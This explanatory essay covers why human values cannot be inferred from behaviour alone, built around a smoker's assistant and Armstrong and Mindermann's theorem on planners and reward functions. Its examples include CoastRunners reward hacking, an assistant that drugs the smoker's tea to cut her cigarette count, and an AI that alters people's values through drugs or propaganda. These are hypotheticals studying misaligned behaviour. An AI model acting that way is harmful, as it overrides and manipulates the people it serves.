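# Inferring human values from behaviour: the choice of interpretation, and people who do not fit the model of an agent

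## What must be decided before behaviour says anything about values

Value learning means building an AI that learns what people value and acts on it. People's brains don't hold a list of values that an AI could read, so the AI has to infer them from what people do and say. Economists have tried to infer preferences from purchases since the 1930s, and machine-learning researchers took up a version of the problem around 2000. Both found that one record of behaviour fits many sets of values, and that the set an observer infers depends on decisions the observer made before looking at the record.

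Suppose a woman smokes on eight evenings in ten, but each morning she would like someone to lock that evening's cigarettes away. An AI assistant whose job is to serve her values controls the cupboard where they are kept. What should it do at seven in the evening?

Two observers could have a complete record of a smoker's life, including every cigarette and every morning request that her assistant lock the cigarettes in a cupboard, and still disagree about what she wants. The first thinks she wants to be a non-smoker and that her evening smoking is a lapse, so the assistant should lock the cupboard. The second thinks she likes smoking and makes the morning requests out of guilt, so the assistant should leave it unlocked. Both would give the same odds that she will smoke next Tuesday. They disagree about which of her acts are mistakes, and the record does not contain that information.

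The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people like her for years. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) describes a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the disposal, swearing never again, and three hours later is out looking for a shop that is still open. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) distinguishes this from the ordinary way wants change over a day. Someone who expects to want the late film might plan for that want by booking a hotel room with a television, or try to defeat it by asking for a room without one. The smoker is trying to defeat a later want, so "give her what she wants at the time" doesn't settle what the assistant should do. Schelling asked of friends who promise to hold someone to a resolution, "how do we decide which side we are on?"

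Most people side with the morning self who wants to quit smoking over the evening self who wants a cigarette. Schelling mostly did too, but he distrusted how easily people reach that judgement. He pointed out that he wrote only when awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed never got to argue its case, and that as an ex-smoker he had his own reasons for wanting people near him not to smoke. He also thought some attempts to quit were so hopeless that giving in might be better than endless relapse. It is also easy, in the morning, to resolve not to smoke that evening.

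### The vocabulary

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) provide terms for stating the two observers' disagreement precisely.

A *policy* describes what someone would do in every situation. The smoker's policy covers her evenings, her morning requests, and situations that have never come up, such as a visit from a friend with asthma. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a policy as a fixed rule from situations to actions, without randomness. The "eight evenings in ten" must then come from differences between the evenings, though Armstrong and Mindermann note that the set-up can also imitate chance.

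A *reward function* gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. Suppose the smoker's reward function gives an evening cigarette 10 for the pleasure and subtracts 18 for how she feels the next morning, for a total of −8.

A *planner* is the process, rational or flawed, that turns a reward function into a policy. With the numbers above, a flawless planner produces a policy of never smoking. A planner can instead have a well-known human flaw, hyperbolic discounting, which shrinks future rewards steeply at first and then more gently. In a simple version, the planner divides the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *d*, where a step is half a day. In the evening, the pleasure counts in full, at 10, and the next morning's harm counts as 18/2 = 9, so she smokes. On the morning before, the pleasure is one step away and counts as 10/2 = 5, while the harm is two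 steps away and counts as 18/3 = 6, so she asks for the lock. The same values produce both acts. Because the evening difference is small, slightly less pleasure on some evenings would explain the two in ten when she doesn't smoke.

Those numbers express the first observer's account, but the second observer's can fit her behaviour equally well. Suppose the harm the next morning is only 5, so that each cigarette leaves her 5 better off. Suppose also that her planner is sound in the evening but tends to triple the harm when she wakes with a sore throat. In the morning she weighs a benefit of 10 against a harm of 15 and asks for the lock. In the evening she weighs 10 against 5 and smokes, except on the two evenings when she is still alarmed. A *decomposition* of the observed policy is any pairing of a planner with a reward function that together produce it.

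*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) methods infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Applied to the smoker, an IRL method would return a value like the 18 or the 5, depending on the planner it assumes. More observation would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even perfect knowledge of a policy does not determine the reward function. Value learning is a larger task because the assistant must also decide what to do about the cupboard.

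*Regret* measures what a wrong answer costs. It is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one for a given reward function:

Reg(π, R) = V(best policy for R, R) − V(π, R)

Here V(π, R) is the total reward, as R counts it, that someone can expect from following policy π. Over ten evenings the smoker's regret comes out like this:

| | If the next morning costs 18 | If the next morning costs 5 |
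|---|---|---|
| Assistant locks the cupboard | 0 | 50 |
| Assistant leaves it open, and she smokes eight times | 64 | 10 |

Locking is perfect under the first reward function and the worst thing the assistant could do under the second, where the best policy is to smoke every evening.

### Revealed preference

The oldest procedure for inferring values from behaviour leaves no room for mistaken choices. Paul Samuelson, an American economist, introduced revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left her better or worse off. If a shopper takes one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she prefers the first. Samuelson meant this as a definition, with no reference to anything in the shopper's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely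 not followed him that far, and a psychological notion of preference now seems to dominate the field.

In the vocabulary above, revealed preference assumes that the planner is flawless and infers the reward function directly from the choices. The smoker's choices within a single day contradict each other under this assumption. At nine in the evening she has the packet in front of her, could leave it, and smokes, which implies that she prefers smoking. But that morning she chose to hand the assistant the key, which implies that she prefers an evening without smoking. An economist could remove the contradiction by treating "a cigarette as judged in the morning" and "a cigarette as judged in the evening" as two different goods, but this gives the assistant no guidance on whether to open the cupboard.

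An observer must also decide what a person thought she was choosing before the choice can be evidence of what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes a long route through a neighbourhood, past a noodle shop that happens to be closed. Her route is evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but it isn't evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

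A weaker version of Samuelson's idea is still common. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies the thesis that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences as a working assumption of research on making AI do what people want. Because this version allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which acts are mistakes.

An AI could also serve something other than a person's choices. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that aligns with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and argues that the differences are significant. They plainly matter for the smoker. An assistant that follows her latest instruction opens the cupboard at nine, while one that looks after her interests, if that means her health, keeps it shut. AI Safety Book's *Preferences* defines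 ideal preferences as those a person would hold with perfect information and judgment. These don't settle her case, because she may already know everything there is to know about lung cancer, which leaves only perfect judgment, and the two observers disagree about what that would be.

### Five decisions

Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that inferring any values from a human requires a theory, because a human is a physical object that behaves like an agent only some of the time and under some conditions. He lists five things the inference depends on and holds that there is no single privileged way to settle them. Each one affects which values we infer for the smoker.

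1. What state the environment is in. Watch her at home with a packet on the table and she cares a good deal about cigarettes; watch her on a week's walk, far from any shop, and she may seem hardly to care.
2. Which physical system counts as the person. If her nicotine dependence is part of her, the craving is one of her wants, and if it is more like a rash, the assistant should help her get rid of it.
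3. How to infer preferences from that system. Counting cigarettes favours the open cupboard, and asking her over breakfast favours the lock.
4. How to resolve inconsistencies. She has eight evenings on one side and ten mornings on the other, and a plain count, a weighting by strength of feeling and a rule that the calmer self wins need not agree.
5. How to extrapolate to new situations. If someone invents a harmless cigarette, she should welcome it if she minds the damage and refuse it if she minds the dependence, and nothing she has done so far separates the two.

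One objection is that the first decision is harmless. People like different foods in different places, so an assistant could learn what a person wants in each environment, learn which environment she prefers, and put her there. Steiner answers that this builds the large set of preferences out of small local ones and assumes that the local ones are consistent, which they often aren't. The smoker can want opposite things done with the same packet of cigarettes, in the same kitchen, at different times on the same day.

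Schelling went further than most economists would by suggesting that a human being may be best modelled as several alternating individuals, depending on the body chemistry of the moment, with none of them uniquely the person. Under American law, as he described it, no self is treated as the authentic one. A guest at a "fat farm" cannot bind the management in advance to keep her there when she asks to leave, and the management cannot argue that its contract was with the authentic guest and that the one asking to leave is an impostor. In practice, this rule favours whichever self is speaking, so an assistant that followed it would obey a person's current request even if they had earlier told it to refuse.

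Evans and colleagues show that the third can reverse the conclusion. They built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together, and gave it three short walks by one simulated diner who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the diner prefers doughnuts. Their model allows for people who set out for one place and give in to temptation on the way, and from the same walks it infers a 0.59 probability that the diner prefers the café. That is only weak support for the café, and the probability rises as the modellers lower the chance they assign in advance to random error, so the result also depends on that assumption.

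They also warn that a model could accurately predict the behaviour of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and still miss what she values. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly argues that people attribute preferences to one another in order to satisfy them, which is a different task from predicting their behaviour.

For the fourth, Schelling saw no agreed way to weight the two selves against each other, and they can't easily bargain because they are never present at the same time. He reports a proposal by the philosopher Jon Elster that the authentic self is the one that plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, while its rival thinks only of the present episode. This would favour the smoker's morning self. It is the best rule on offer here, but the contrast it relies on is less clear in Schelling's own cases. He observed that the weaker self is often just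 as ingenious at getting round the stronger one's precautions. A smoker who hides a spare packet on Sunday for Wednesday night, for example, is also planning ahead.

### Goodhart's law

An assistant that only described the smoker could get her wrong without doing much harm, but one that acts on its description is subject to Goodhart's law. Optimising a measure tends to break its link with what it was meant to measure. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Suppose that a test of a hundred questions tracks how well educated pupils are. A school that rearranges everything to raise the scores will teach the hundred answers and little else, so the pupils' education will get worse even as their scores rise.

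AI systems readily find ways to score well without doing what their designers intended. Armstrong and Mindermann cite CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI trained to score points never finished the course. It had found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles.

Suppose the assistant accepts the first observer's interpretation and measures its success by how many cigarettes she smokes per week. With a little effort, it locks the cupboard, as she asked. If it tries harder, it cancels her dinners with friends who smoke. If it tries harder still, it puts a sedative in her evening tea, and the count drops to zero. On the ordinary evenings that supplied the data, smoking less may well have gone with a better life as the first observer judges it, but an assistant that pushes hard to lower the count creates situations unlike those evenings, where that link can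 fail. The second observer's interpretation is no safer, because an assistant that maximises her smoking has a reason to make her more addicted.

In the school example, everyone knows that the test stood in for education, so everyone can say what went wrong. The smoker's two observers would both object to the sedative, but they never agreed on what the cigarette count stood in for, so they have no common standard for judging how far the assistant has strayed.

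## Why complete knowledge of behaviour leaves the values open

Even a complete record of behaviour would not settle the argument between the smoker's two observers. Armstrong and Mindermann, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, consider an observer who knows everything a record could ever contain. This observer knows the person's whole policy. The observer also knows her environment, meaning which situations she can be in, what she can do in each, and how likely each act is to lead to each next situation. The observer can already predict everything she will do, so another year of watching her couldn't change the observer's mind about what she values.

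The observer still doesn't know the smoker's planner. A planner turns every possible reward function into a policy, but the smoker has only one reward function, so watching her reveals only one of the planner's outputs. With a full description of her planner, the observer could work out whether she would still smoke in the evening if she cared twice as much about her lungs. Even complete knowledge of her policy isn't enough to work that out.

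### Any values can produce any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 is short:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Any policy π is compatible with any reward function R, because one possible planner produces π from every reward function, including R. An observer who leaves the planner open therefore can't rule out any values. If the observer has already settled on a planner, there is at least one reward function from which that planner produces the policy, provided it can produce the policy at all. The values the observer infers then depend on which planner they chose.

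This looks like a trick, because a planner that ignores a person's values hardly deserves the name. But the theorem doesn't depend on planners of that sort. Cut the smoker's life down to a single step, with a packet on the table and a choice between lighting up and not. She always lights up. Armstrong and Mindermann let rewards run from −1 to 1, and at least three decompositions fit her:

| | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | Her planner | What would serve her |
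|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to smoke and chooses well | 1 | −1 | Picks the act with the higher reward | An open cupboard |
| She wants not to smoke and chooses perversely | −1 | 1 | Picks the act with the lower reward | A locked cupboard |
| She wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Lights up whatever the rewards are | Either |

The perverse planner does respond to her values, since she would stop smoking if the two rewards were swapped. Armstrong and Mindermann construct such planners by defining, for any planner p, a negative planner −p that treats every reward function R as p would treat −R. If p and R together produce a policy, then −p and −R produce it too, because the two minus signs cancel. Every account that fits a person's behaviour therefore has a counterpart that fits equally well, in which both her values and her planner are reversed.

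Nobody would believe the mirror-image account of a real woman, in which she eats the food she hates and jumps clear of the buses she wants to be hit by. But her policy is the same in this account as in the ordinary one, so we must be rejecting it because of something we already believe about how people choose. The two observers' accounts, which count the next morning as a loss to her of 18 or 5, also explain the same behaviour with different values, but the difference is less extreme. Neither account is absurd, so it is harder to say which of our beliefs would rule one of them out.

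### What a wrong guess can cost

An assistant that can't tell which reward function is hers still has to decide whether to lock the cupboard. In the one-step case, the most she can lose by its choice is 2, if she ends up with −1 when she could have had 1. Both choices risk that loss, because she may want not to smoke when the cupboard is left open, or want to smoke when it is locked.

Suppose the assistant locks the cupboard with probability *q*. If she wants to smoke, her expected reward is (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*, and the regret is 2*q*. If she wants not to smoke, the regret is 2(1 − *q*). The larger of these two regrets is smallest when *q* is one half. The assistant therefore can't do better than a coin toss, which still has an expected regret of 1, half of the worst possible loss.

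Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that the same holds for longer lives and more choices. They studied an AI whose reward signals may be false, such as a household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. The robot could distrust the shower reading and bake cakes instead, but if any reading may be false, the cake reading may be the false one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI in this position has no more information about the true reward than one that has never been told what it is.

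The proof uses the mirror image again. (Everitt and colleagues use rewards from 0 to 1 and subtract them from 1, but it works the same way on the scale used here.) Whatever policy π the AI follows, its total reward under −R is minus its total under R. Write *best* and *worst* for the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get under R. Then:

Reg(π, R) = best − V(π, R)

Reg(π, −R) = V(π, R) − worst

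The two regrets add up to best − worst, which is the largest regret anyone could have under R, so they can't both be less than half of it. If we choose the R with the widest gap between best and worst, it follows that for every policy there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

An AI that infers one reward function R and fully optimises it risks the whole gap between the best and worst policies if the true reward is −R, because the best policy for R is the worst for −R. That is presumably why Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as "near-maximal" in their introduction, although the theorem they borrow guarantees only half of that gap.

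The bound concerns the worst case, so the perverse smoker counts as much as the ordinary one. If the assistant were 99 per cent sure that she wants to smoke, it could leave the cupboard open at an expected regret of 0.02, but that confidence would have to rest on an assumption about her planner. Everitt and colleagues don't consider their result surprising, and they take it as a reason to spell out what an AI may assume. Their positive results require that the signal is certain to be sound in some situations and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. For the smoker, a comparable assumption would be that whatever she decides at breakfast is not a mistake.

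### Two milder ambiguities

Researchers knew long before 2018 that behaviour doesn't single out one reward function, even for someone who never makes a mistake. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which introduced IRL, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions that make a given policy the best one. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh divided this ambiguity into a part that doesn't matter and a part that experiments can remove.

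The part that doesn't matter is about units. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what someone should do, just as it makes no difference whether a shopkeeper counts profits in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh also include total indifference in this part. If a person values everything equally, any behaviour is as good as any other, including the behaviour we see, so no experiment can rule indifference out. They don't require an IRL method to get that case right.

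The other part comes from watching someone in too few environments. If the smoker chooses flawlessly, an experimenter can learn whether she minds the damage or the dependence by offering her a harmless cigarette. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design the environments can recover a flawless chooser's reward function, up to the choice of units, from a small number of them.

Some reward functions that look quite different also agree in one environment and come apart in another. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general form for an assumed planner that makes random errors. Attach any number Φ(s) to each situation s, and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking act a there with:

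r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (the expected value of Φ in the next situation)

Here β is the discount factor, which measures how much a reward one step later counts now. On each step, the extra terms subtract β times the next situation's Φ from the person's reward. On the next step they add that Φ, which is worth β times as much when valued from the step before, so the two cancel. Every plan therefore gains the same amount, and her behaviour doesn't change. No amount of data from that one environment is enough to distinguish the two rewards. But the cancellation depends on how likely each act is to lead to each situation, so it can fail once the environment changes.

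None of this settles what a smoker values if she may be making mistakes. Suppose she accepts the harmless cigarette. She may have minded only the damage, or she may mind the dependence and have lapsed again. The observers can also disagree about whether her act in any new environment is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a third kind of ambiguity, worse than the others because watching someone in more environments may not remove it.

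Watching more people doesn't remove the ambiguity either, unless someone says how wrong they can be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards from several people who all choose imperfectly. The researcher sets a limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy, and rules out every reward function under which that person would exceed the limit. Under certain conditions the remaining reward functions converge on the right ones, even if nobody in the group chose nearly optimally. But the researcher has to supply the limits, and the proofs assume that they don't exclude the right rewards. The one-step smoker's two observers disagree about what her limit should be. A limit of 0.5 would rule out the account in which she wants not to smoke, because each cigarette would then leave her 2 short of the best policy,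 while a limit of 2 would rule out nothing.

In practice, people who infer rewards usually avoid the problem by assumption, sometimes with good results. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how both economists and machine-learning researchers start by assuming that people maximise expected reward. They report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn what travellers want from a route, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Route choice is an easy case, however, because most drivers would agree that a missed exit was a mistake, and hardly anyone tries in advance to stop themselves from taking a particular road.

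### Competent agents in new environments

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) set aside human irrationality, one possible source of these difficulties, and ask how well an observer can predict what an AI system will do in a new environment. They assume that the system always picks what it expects to work best, that it has correctly learned what its choices lead to in its training environment, and that the observer can see the measure of success it is pursuing.

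One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which I'll call A and B only for convenience here.

Four patients in every ten have good blood pressure. Treatment B works for all four and treatment A for two. The AI then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The observer can't tell which treatment it will choose for them. B is ahead by two patients on the original four, but nobody has seen how the other six respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is good. The AI may believe anything about those six, from B working for all of them and A for none to the reverse, so it could estimate that B is ahead by as many as eight patients in ten or behind by as many as four.

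Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when an observer can rule out at least one decision after a change of this kind. Ruling one out is easier when the new conditions were already common in training. If the AI knows that something has changed but has no information about how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

They also consider an AI whose real aim differs from the measure the observer can see. If nothing limits the difference, the AI's past behaviour puts no limit on what it will prefer in the new environment. Suppose instead that a treatment that succeeds on the visible measure also succeeds by the AI's real aim at least 90 per cent of the time. Then the observer can be sure only that B is behind by no more than 6.4 patients in ten, compared with 4 before. The smoker's assistant is in a weaker position than any of these observers, because it doesn't know what she is aiming at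 or how competently she pursues it.

### Are equal predictions good enough?

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong replies to the objection that the choice between two decompositions makes no practical difference if they predict the same behaviour in every situation. He uses a joke theory of gravity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's general relativity requires. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but this does not matter in practice, because an engineer who believed in the angels would put a satellite in the same orbit.

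Two decompositions of the smoker's behaviour are like this in one respect, since nothing she does will ever change their relative probability. But an AI will act very differently depending on which reward function it maximises, locking the cupboard under one and opening it under the other.

A commenter on Armstrong's post complicates the contrast by noting that someone who cared about angels might well act differently depending on which theory of gravity they believed. So theories that make the same predictions are interchangeable only for people who don't care about what the theories disagree on. I think this strengthens the reply.

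 Few people have any stake in the angels, but what the smoker values is the one thing her assistant most needs to get right.

Another comment suggests that an AI might conclude that someone who drinks coffee every morning doesn't really want it, and that the habit is a limitation to help her overcome. It might similarly conclude that she wants heroin and is mistaken in not trying it, since after trying it she would behave like someone who wanted it. Both conclusions can be consistent with everything she does.

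The assistant might act on one decomposition and still not find out later whether it was wrong. Suppose it locks the cupboard for a year and she thanks it. Her policy already included the thanks, so both observers expected them. The observer who thinks she wants to quit attributes them to sound judgement, and the one who thinks she likes smoking attributes them to the same guilt that made her ask for the lock.

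Armstrong and Mindermann extend this to an AI that can change how a person behaves through propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. In one decomposition, she is rational throughout, and after the intervention she values whatever she then pursues. In another, her values have not changed and the AI has overridden them. Both predict her behaviour perfectly, before and after the intervention. But an AI that accepts the first has a reason to intervene, because it can turn her into someone very easy to satisfy.

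### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that nobody can get from what *is* to what *ought to be* without extra assumptions. In their comparison, the person's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought".

The comparison with Hume's problem fits one half of a decomposition better than the other. "She wants to stop smoking" looks like a statement of fact about her, like "she has a headache". Other people can't be certain from her behaviour that she has a headache, but that doesn't make it an "ought". Seen this way, Theorem 1 is about a hidden cause that leaves too few traces, like the medical AI's beliefs about the six patients. More facts might then help. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the details of how someone reaches a decision could distinguish between accounts that fit her behaviour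 equally well, provided we know what those details mean. More facts wouldn't help with Hume's problem, because each would be another "is" statement.

Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" does seem to arise when an observer calls one of her acts a mistake. The observer is judging her by a standard of how she ought to choose, and two people who knew every fact about her, including those about her brain, could still judge her by different standards. The theorem doesn't address the further question of whether the assistant ought to give her what she values at all. Someone could accept that she wants to smoke and still think the assistant should keep the cupboard locked to protect her health.

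Armstrong and Mindermann also put the point in terms of probability, and this version doesn't depend on Hume:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

To work out how likely the smoker's policy is if she has reward function R, the observer has to average over all the planners she might have, weighting each by its probability, P(p). Without those weights, the average is undefined, and her policy can't be evidence for or against any R. The weights have to come from somewhere other than her policy, and an obvious source is the general scientific preference for simple explanations.

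## Why choosing the simplest explanation does not settle it

A preference for simple explanations solves a problem that looks much like the smoker's. If the sky has been blue every day for a thousand years, most people expect it to be blue tomorrow, although the record fits "always blue" and "blue up to today, green from tomorrow" equally well. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this example to explain the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning. If every possible sequence of sky colours is equally likely, then for every sequence that continues with blue there is another that switches to green, so a thousand years of blue is no evidence about tomorrow. More generally, the theorems show that no learning method does better than guessing when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight on each.

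But an observer does not have to give the explanations equal weight. "Always blue" is the simpler one, and scientists have long given more weight to simpler explanations, a habit philosophers call Occam's razor. To use Occam's razor in a calculation, the observer needs a measure of simplicity.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a program as short as "print 1 a million times" can produce it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list the results. Strings with short programs are rare. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound which implies that at most one string in 512 has a program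 ten or more bits shorter than the string itself.

A *simplicity prior* gives an explanation of complexity K a weight proportional to 2^(−K), so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. No program can compute K for every object, so practical methods can only approximate this prior. Favouring simplicity still works in many fields. Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets compress far better than random ones, and that neural networks favour simple patterns. Networks designed for pictures also learned from tables about airline delays, which the researchers had rearranged into images.

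Preferring the simplest explanation does not help in the same way in value learning. By this measure, the mirror-image account of the smoker, with her values and her planner both reversed, is at most a few bits more complicated than the ordinary one, though it sounds more so. Some equally strange accounts of her are among the simplest there are.

### Three decompositions hardly longer than the policy

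The shortest program that outputs the smoker's whole policy can be turned into a decomposition with very little extra code. Armstrong and Mindermann give three ways to do this and call the results degenerate. Each result fits her behaviour perfectly without explaining any of it.

One interpretation combines an *indifferent planner*, which ignores any reward function it receives and outputs her policy, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Besides the policy, the program needs only an instruction to ignore the input and a zero.

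Another uses a *greedy planner*, which always picks the act with the highest immediate reward and never looks ahead. Its reward function pays her for doing whatever she does:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if her policy π takes act a in situation s, and 0 otherwise

She gets a reward of 1 for smoking on Tuesday evening and 1 for asking for the lock on Wednesday morning, simply because those are the things she does at those times. The planner needs extra code for a loop that goes through the available acts and stores the best so far. The reward function needs extra code to run the policy and check whether the act matches its output.

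The last is the negative of the greedy one, made by adding a couple of minus signs. Its planner picks the act with the lowest reward, and its reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.

An assistant that believed any of these would be useless or harmful. Under the zero reward function, nothing it does to her matters. Under the greedy decomposition, she has never made a mistake, so the assistant has nothing to help her with. Under the negative decomposition, everything she does is a mistake, so the assistant has a reason to stop her from doing anything she would otherwise do.

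Could some other decomposition be much simpler than these? No, because running any planner on its reward function gives back the policy. A program for the decomposition, plus one instruction to run it, is therefore a program for the policy, and the shortest program for the policy can't be longer than that. Putting the two steps together:

K(degenerate decomposition) ≤ K(policy) + a few bits ≤ K(any decomposition that fits) + a few more bits

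So the degenerate decompositions are always among the simplest that fit, whoever the person is.

### Reversing both signs

Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds little complexity. A program needs one minus sign for each, so any decomposition, including one that sensible people would endorse, has a mirror image that is only a few bits longer.

The version with reversed signs might even be a few bits shorter. A planner that looks for the highest reward and one that looks for the lowest can differ by a single symbol. Reversing the signs twice gives back the original, so neither version can be much longer than the other, and their lengths can't be used to tell which is the original.

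An AI that gave the two versions equal weight and considered nothing else would have no reason to prefer one policy over another. If one version were five bits shorter, the AI would favour it by 32 to 1, but a difference that small can depend on the choice of programming language.

### What makes a programming language reasonable

Someone could design a programming language in which the program for the sensible decomposition of the smoker is the single digit 0 and every other decomposition takes an enormous program. The simplest decomposition would then be the sensible one. But the designer would have had to know the sensible decomposition already, so this only moves the decision about the smoker's mistakes into the design of the language.

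Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a language to be *c-reasonable*. This means that constructing the three degenerate decompositions or the mirror image from any given decomposition never adds more than *c* bits. The rigged language fails because these constructions turn its one-bit decomposition into very long ones. The proofs hold for any c-reasonable language, with "a few bits" meaning *c*.

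Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if *c* is one "that we feel is intuitively low enough", and they note that what counts as a reasonable language is an old open problem. Translating from one language to another changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of the translating program, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

Lattimore and Hutter observe that the choice of language can matter a lot for short strings, but that for natural choices the language's quirks disappear once there are more than about a thousand items to explain. A human life easily exceeds that, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Every decomposition of the smoker has to reproduce the same behaviour, so the length of her policy cancels out when we compare them, leaving only the extra bits that each decomposition adds.

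### An invented example

The following numbers are made up, and a real person's policy would be vastly longer.

| | Complexity in bits |
|---|---|
| The smoker's policy | 1,000 |
| A degenerate decomposition | 1,010 |
| A humanly sensible decomposition | 1,200 |

The simplicity prior gives the degenerate decomposition a weight of 2^(−1010) and the sensible one a weight of 2^(−1200). The odds against the sensible one are:

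2^(−1010) / 2^(−1200) = 2^190, or about 1.6 × 10^57 to 1

Correctly calling 190 tosses of a fair coin in a row is about as likely. Watching her for longer can't improve these odds.

The example also shows why the size of *c* matters. With a *c* of 10, the degenerate decomposition is among the simplest and the sensible one is much more complex. With a *c* of 200, both would be among the simplest, and the proof would no longer separate them. One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft raised this problem and asked for an upper limit on *c*, which could be large because it has to cover several constructions at once. The final version defines the condition more carefully but still gives no number. The constructions are short pieces of code in any ordinary programming language, which suggests that *c* is small compared with the complexity of a human being. It may still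 not be small compared with the *extra* complexity of a sensible decomposition, if that extra complexity is itself small.

The 190 bits in the example are therefore a guess about the sensible decomposition, and the proofs don't support it. The parts of the argument have different standing:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Degenerate decompositions are within *c* bits of the simplest that fit | Theorem, for c-reasonable languages |
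| Reversing both signs changes the complexity by at most *c* bits | Theorem, for c-reasonable languages |
| Ordinary programming languages have a small *c* | Informal argument |
| Sensible decompositions are well above the simplest that fit | Conjecture |

If the conjecture is false, a sensible decomposition might be as simple as the degenerate ones, or slightly simpler. Its mirror image would still be almost as simple.

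### Are sensible decompositions really complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim to prove the conjecture, and they explain why a proof is hard. They call a decomposition reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. Anyone who could define "reasonable" precisely enough for a proof would probably have solved the original problem, since an AI could then search for the decomposition that fits the definition. They offer three kinds of evidence instead.

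Human mistakes have a lot of detail. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A sensible decomposition has to specify how far off each price is, why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strongly it affects this particular shopper. The degenerate decompositions contain none of this detail, because in them a person is always right, always wrong, or has nothing to be right or wrong about.

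This shows that a sensible decomposition is long, but so is the policy, which already includes what the shopper would pay for chocolate after seeing any given number. The decomposition adds only how much of that price counts as a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the conjecture depends on this added information.

Their evidence that the extra is large comes from disagreement. They cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles:

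- a certain million dollars, or a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing;
- an 11 per cent chance of one million, or a 10 per cent chance of five million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. This combination violates the standard theory of rational choice, because the second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options. It may be a mistake, or people may reasonably value certainty. Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers.

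So a decomposition of the smoker also contains information about whoever wrote it, such as the culture they grew up in and the arguments they happened to hear last. A program for the decomposition has to include this information, which her policy doesn't contain. Asking her to judge her own mistakes doesn't avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed people's reports of their own values, and other research in which people had trouble seeing their own biases.

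Disagreement is weaker evidence if the AI averages over all decompositions instead of picking the simplest. Suppose the 200 extra bits in the invented example record only choices on which sensible people differ. There could then be about 2^200 sensible decompositions of the smoker. Each is extremely improbable, but their combined weight is about that of a single 1,000-bit explanation, which can be comparable to the weight of the degenerate ones. This would help the assistant little, because each sensible decomposition has a mirror image of nearly the same weight.

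The remaining evidence is that people have searched for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates values from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this indicative but not a proof, which seems right, because philosophers and economists were mostly not looking for short programs. Physics is also unfinished, so a long search without success does not show that no simple rule exists.

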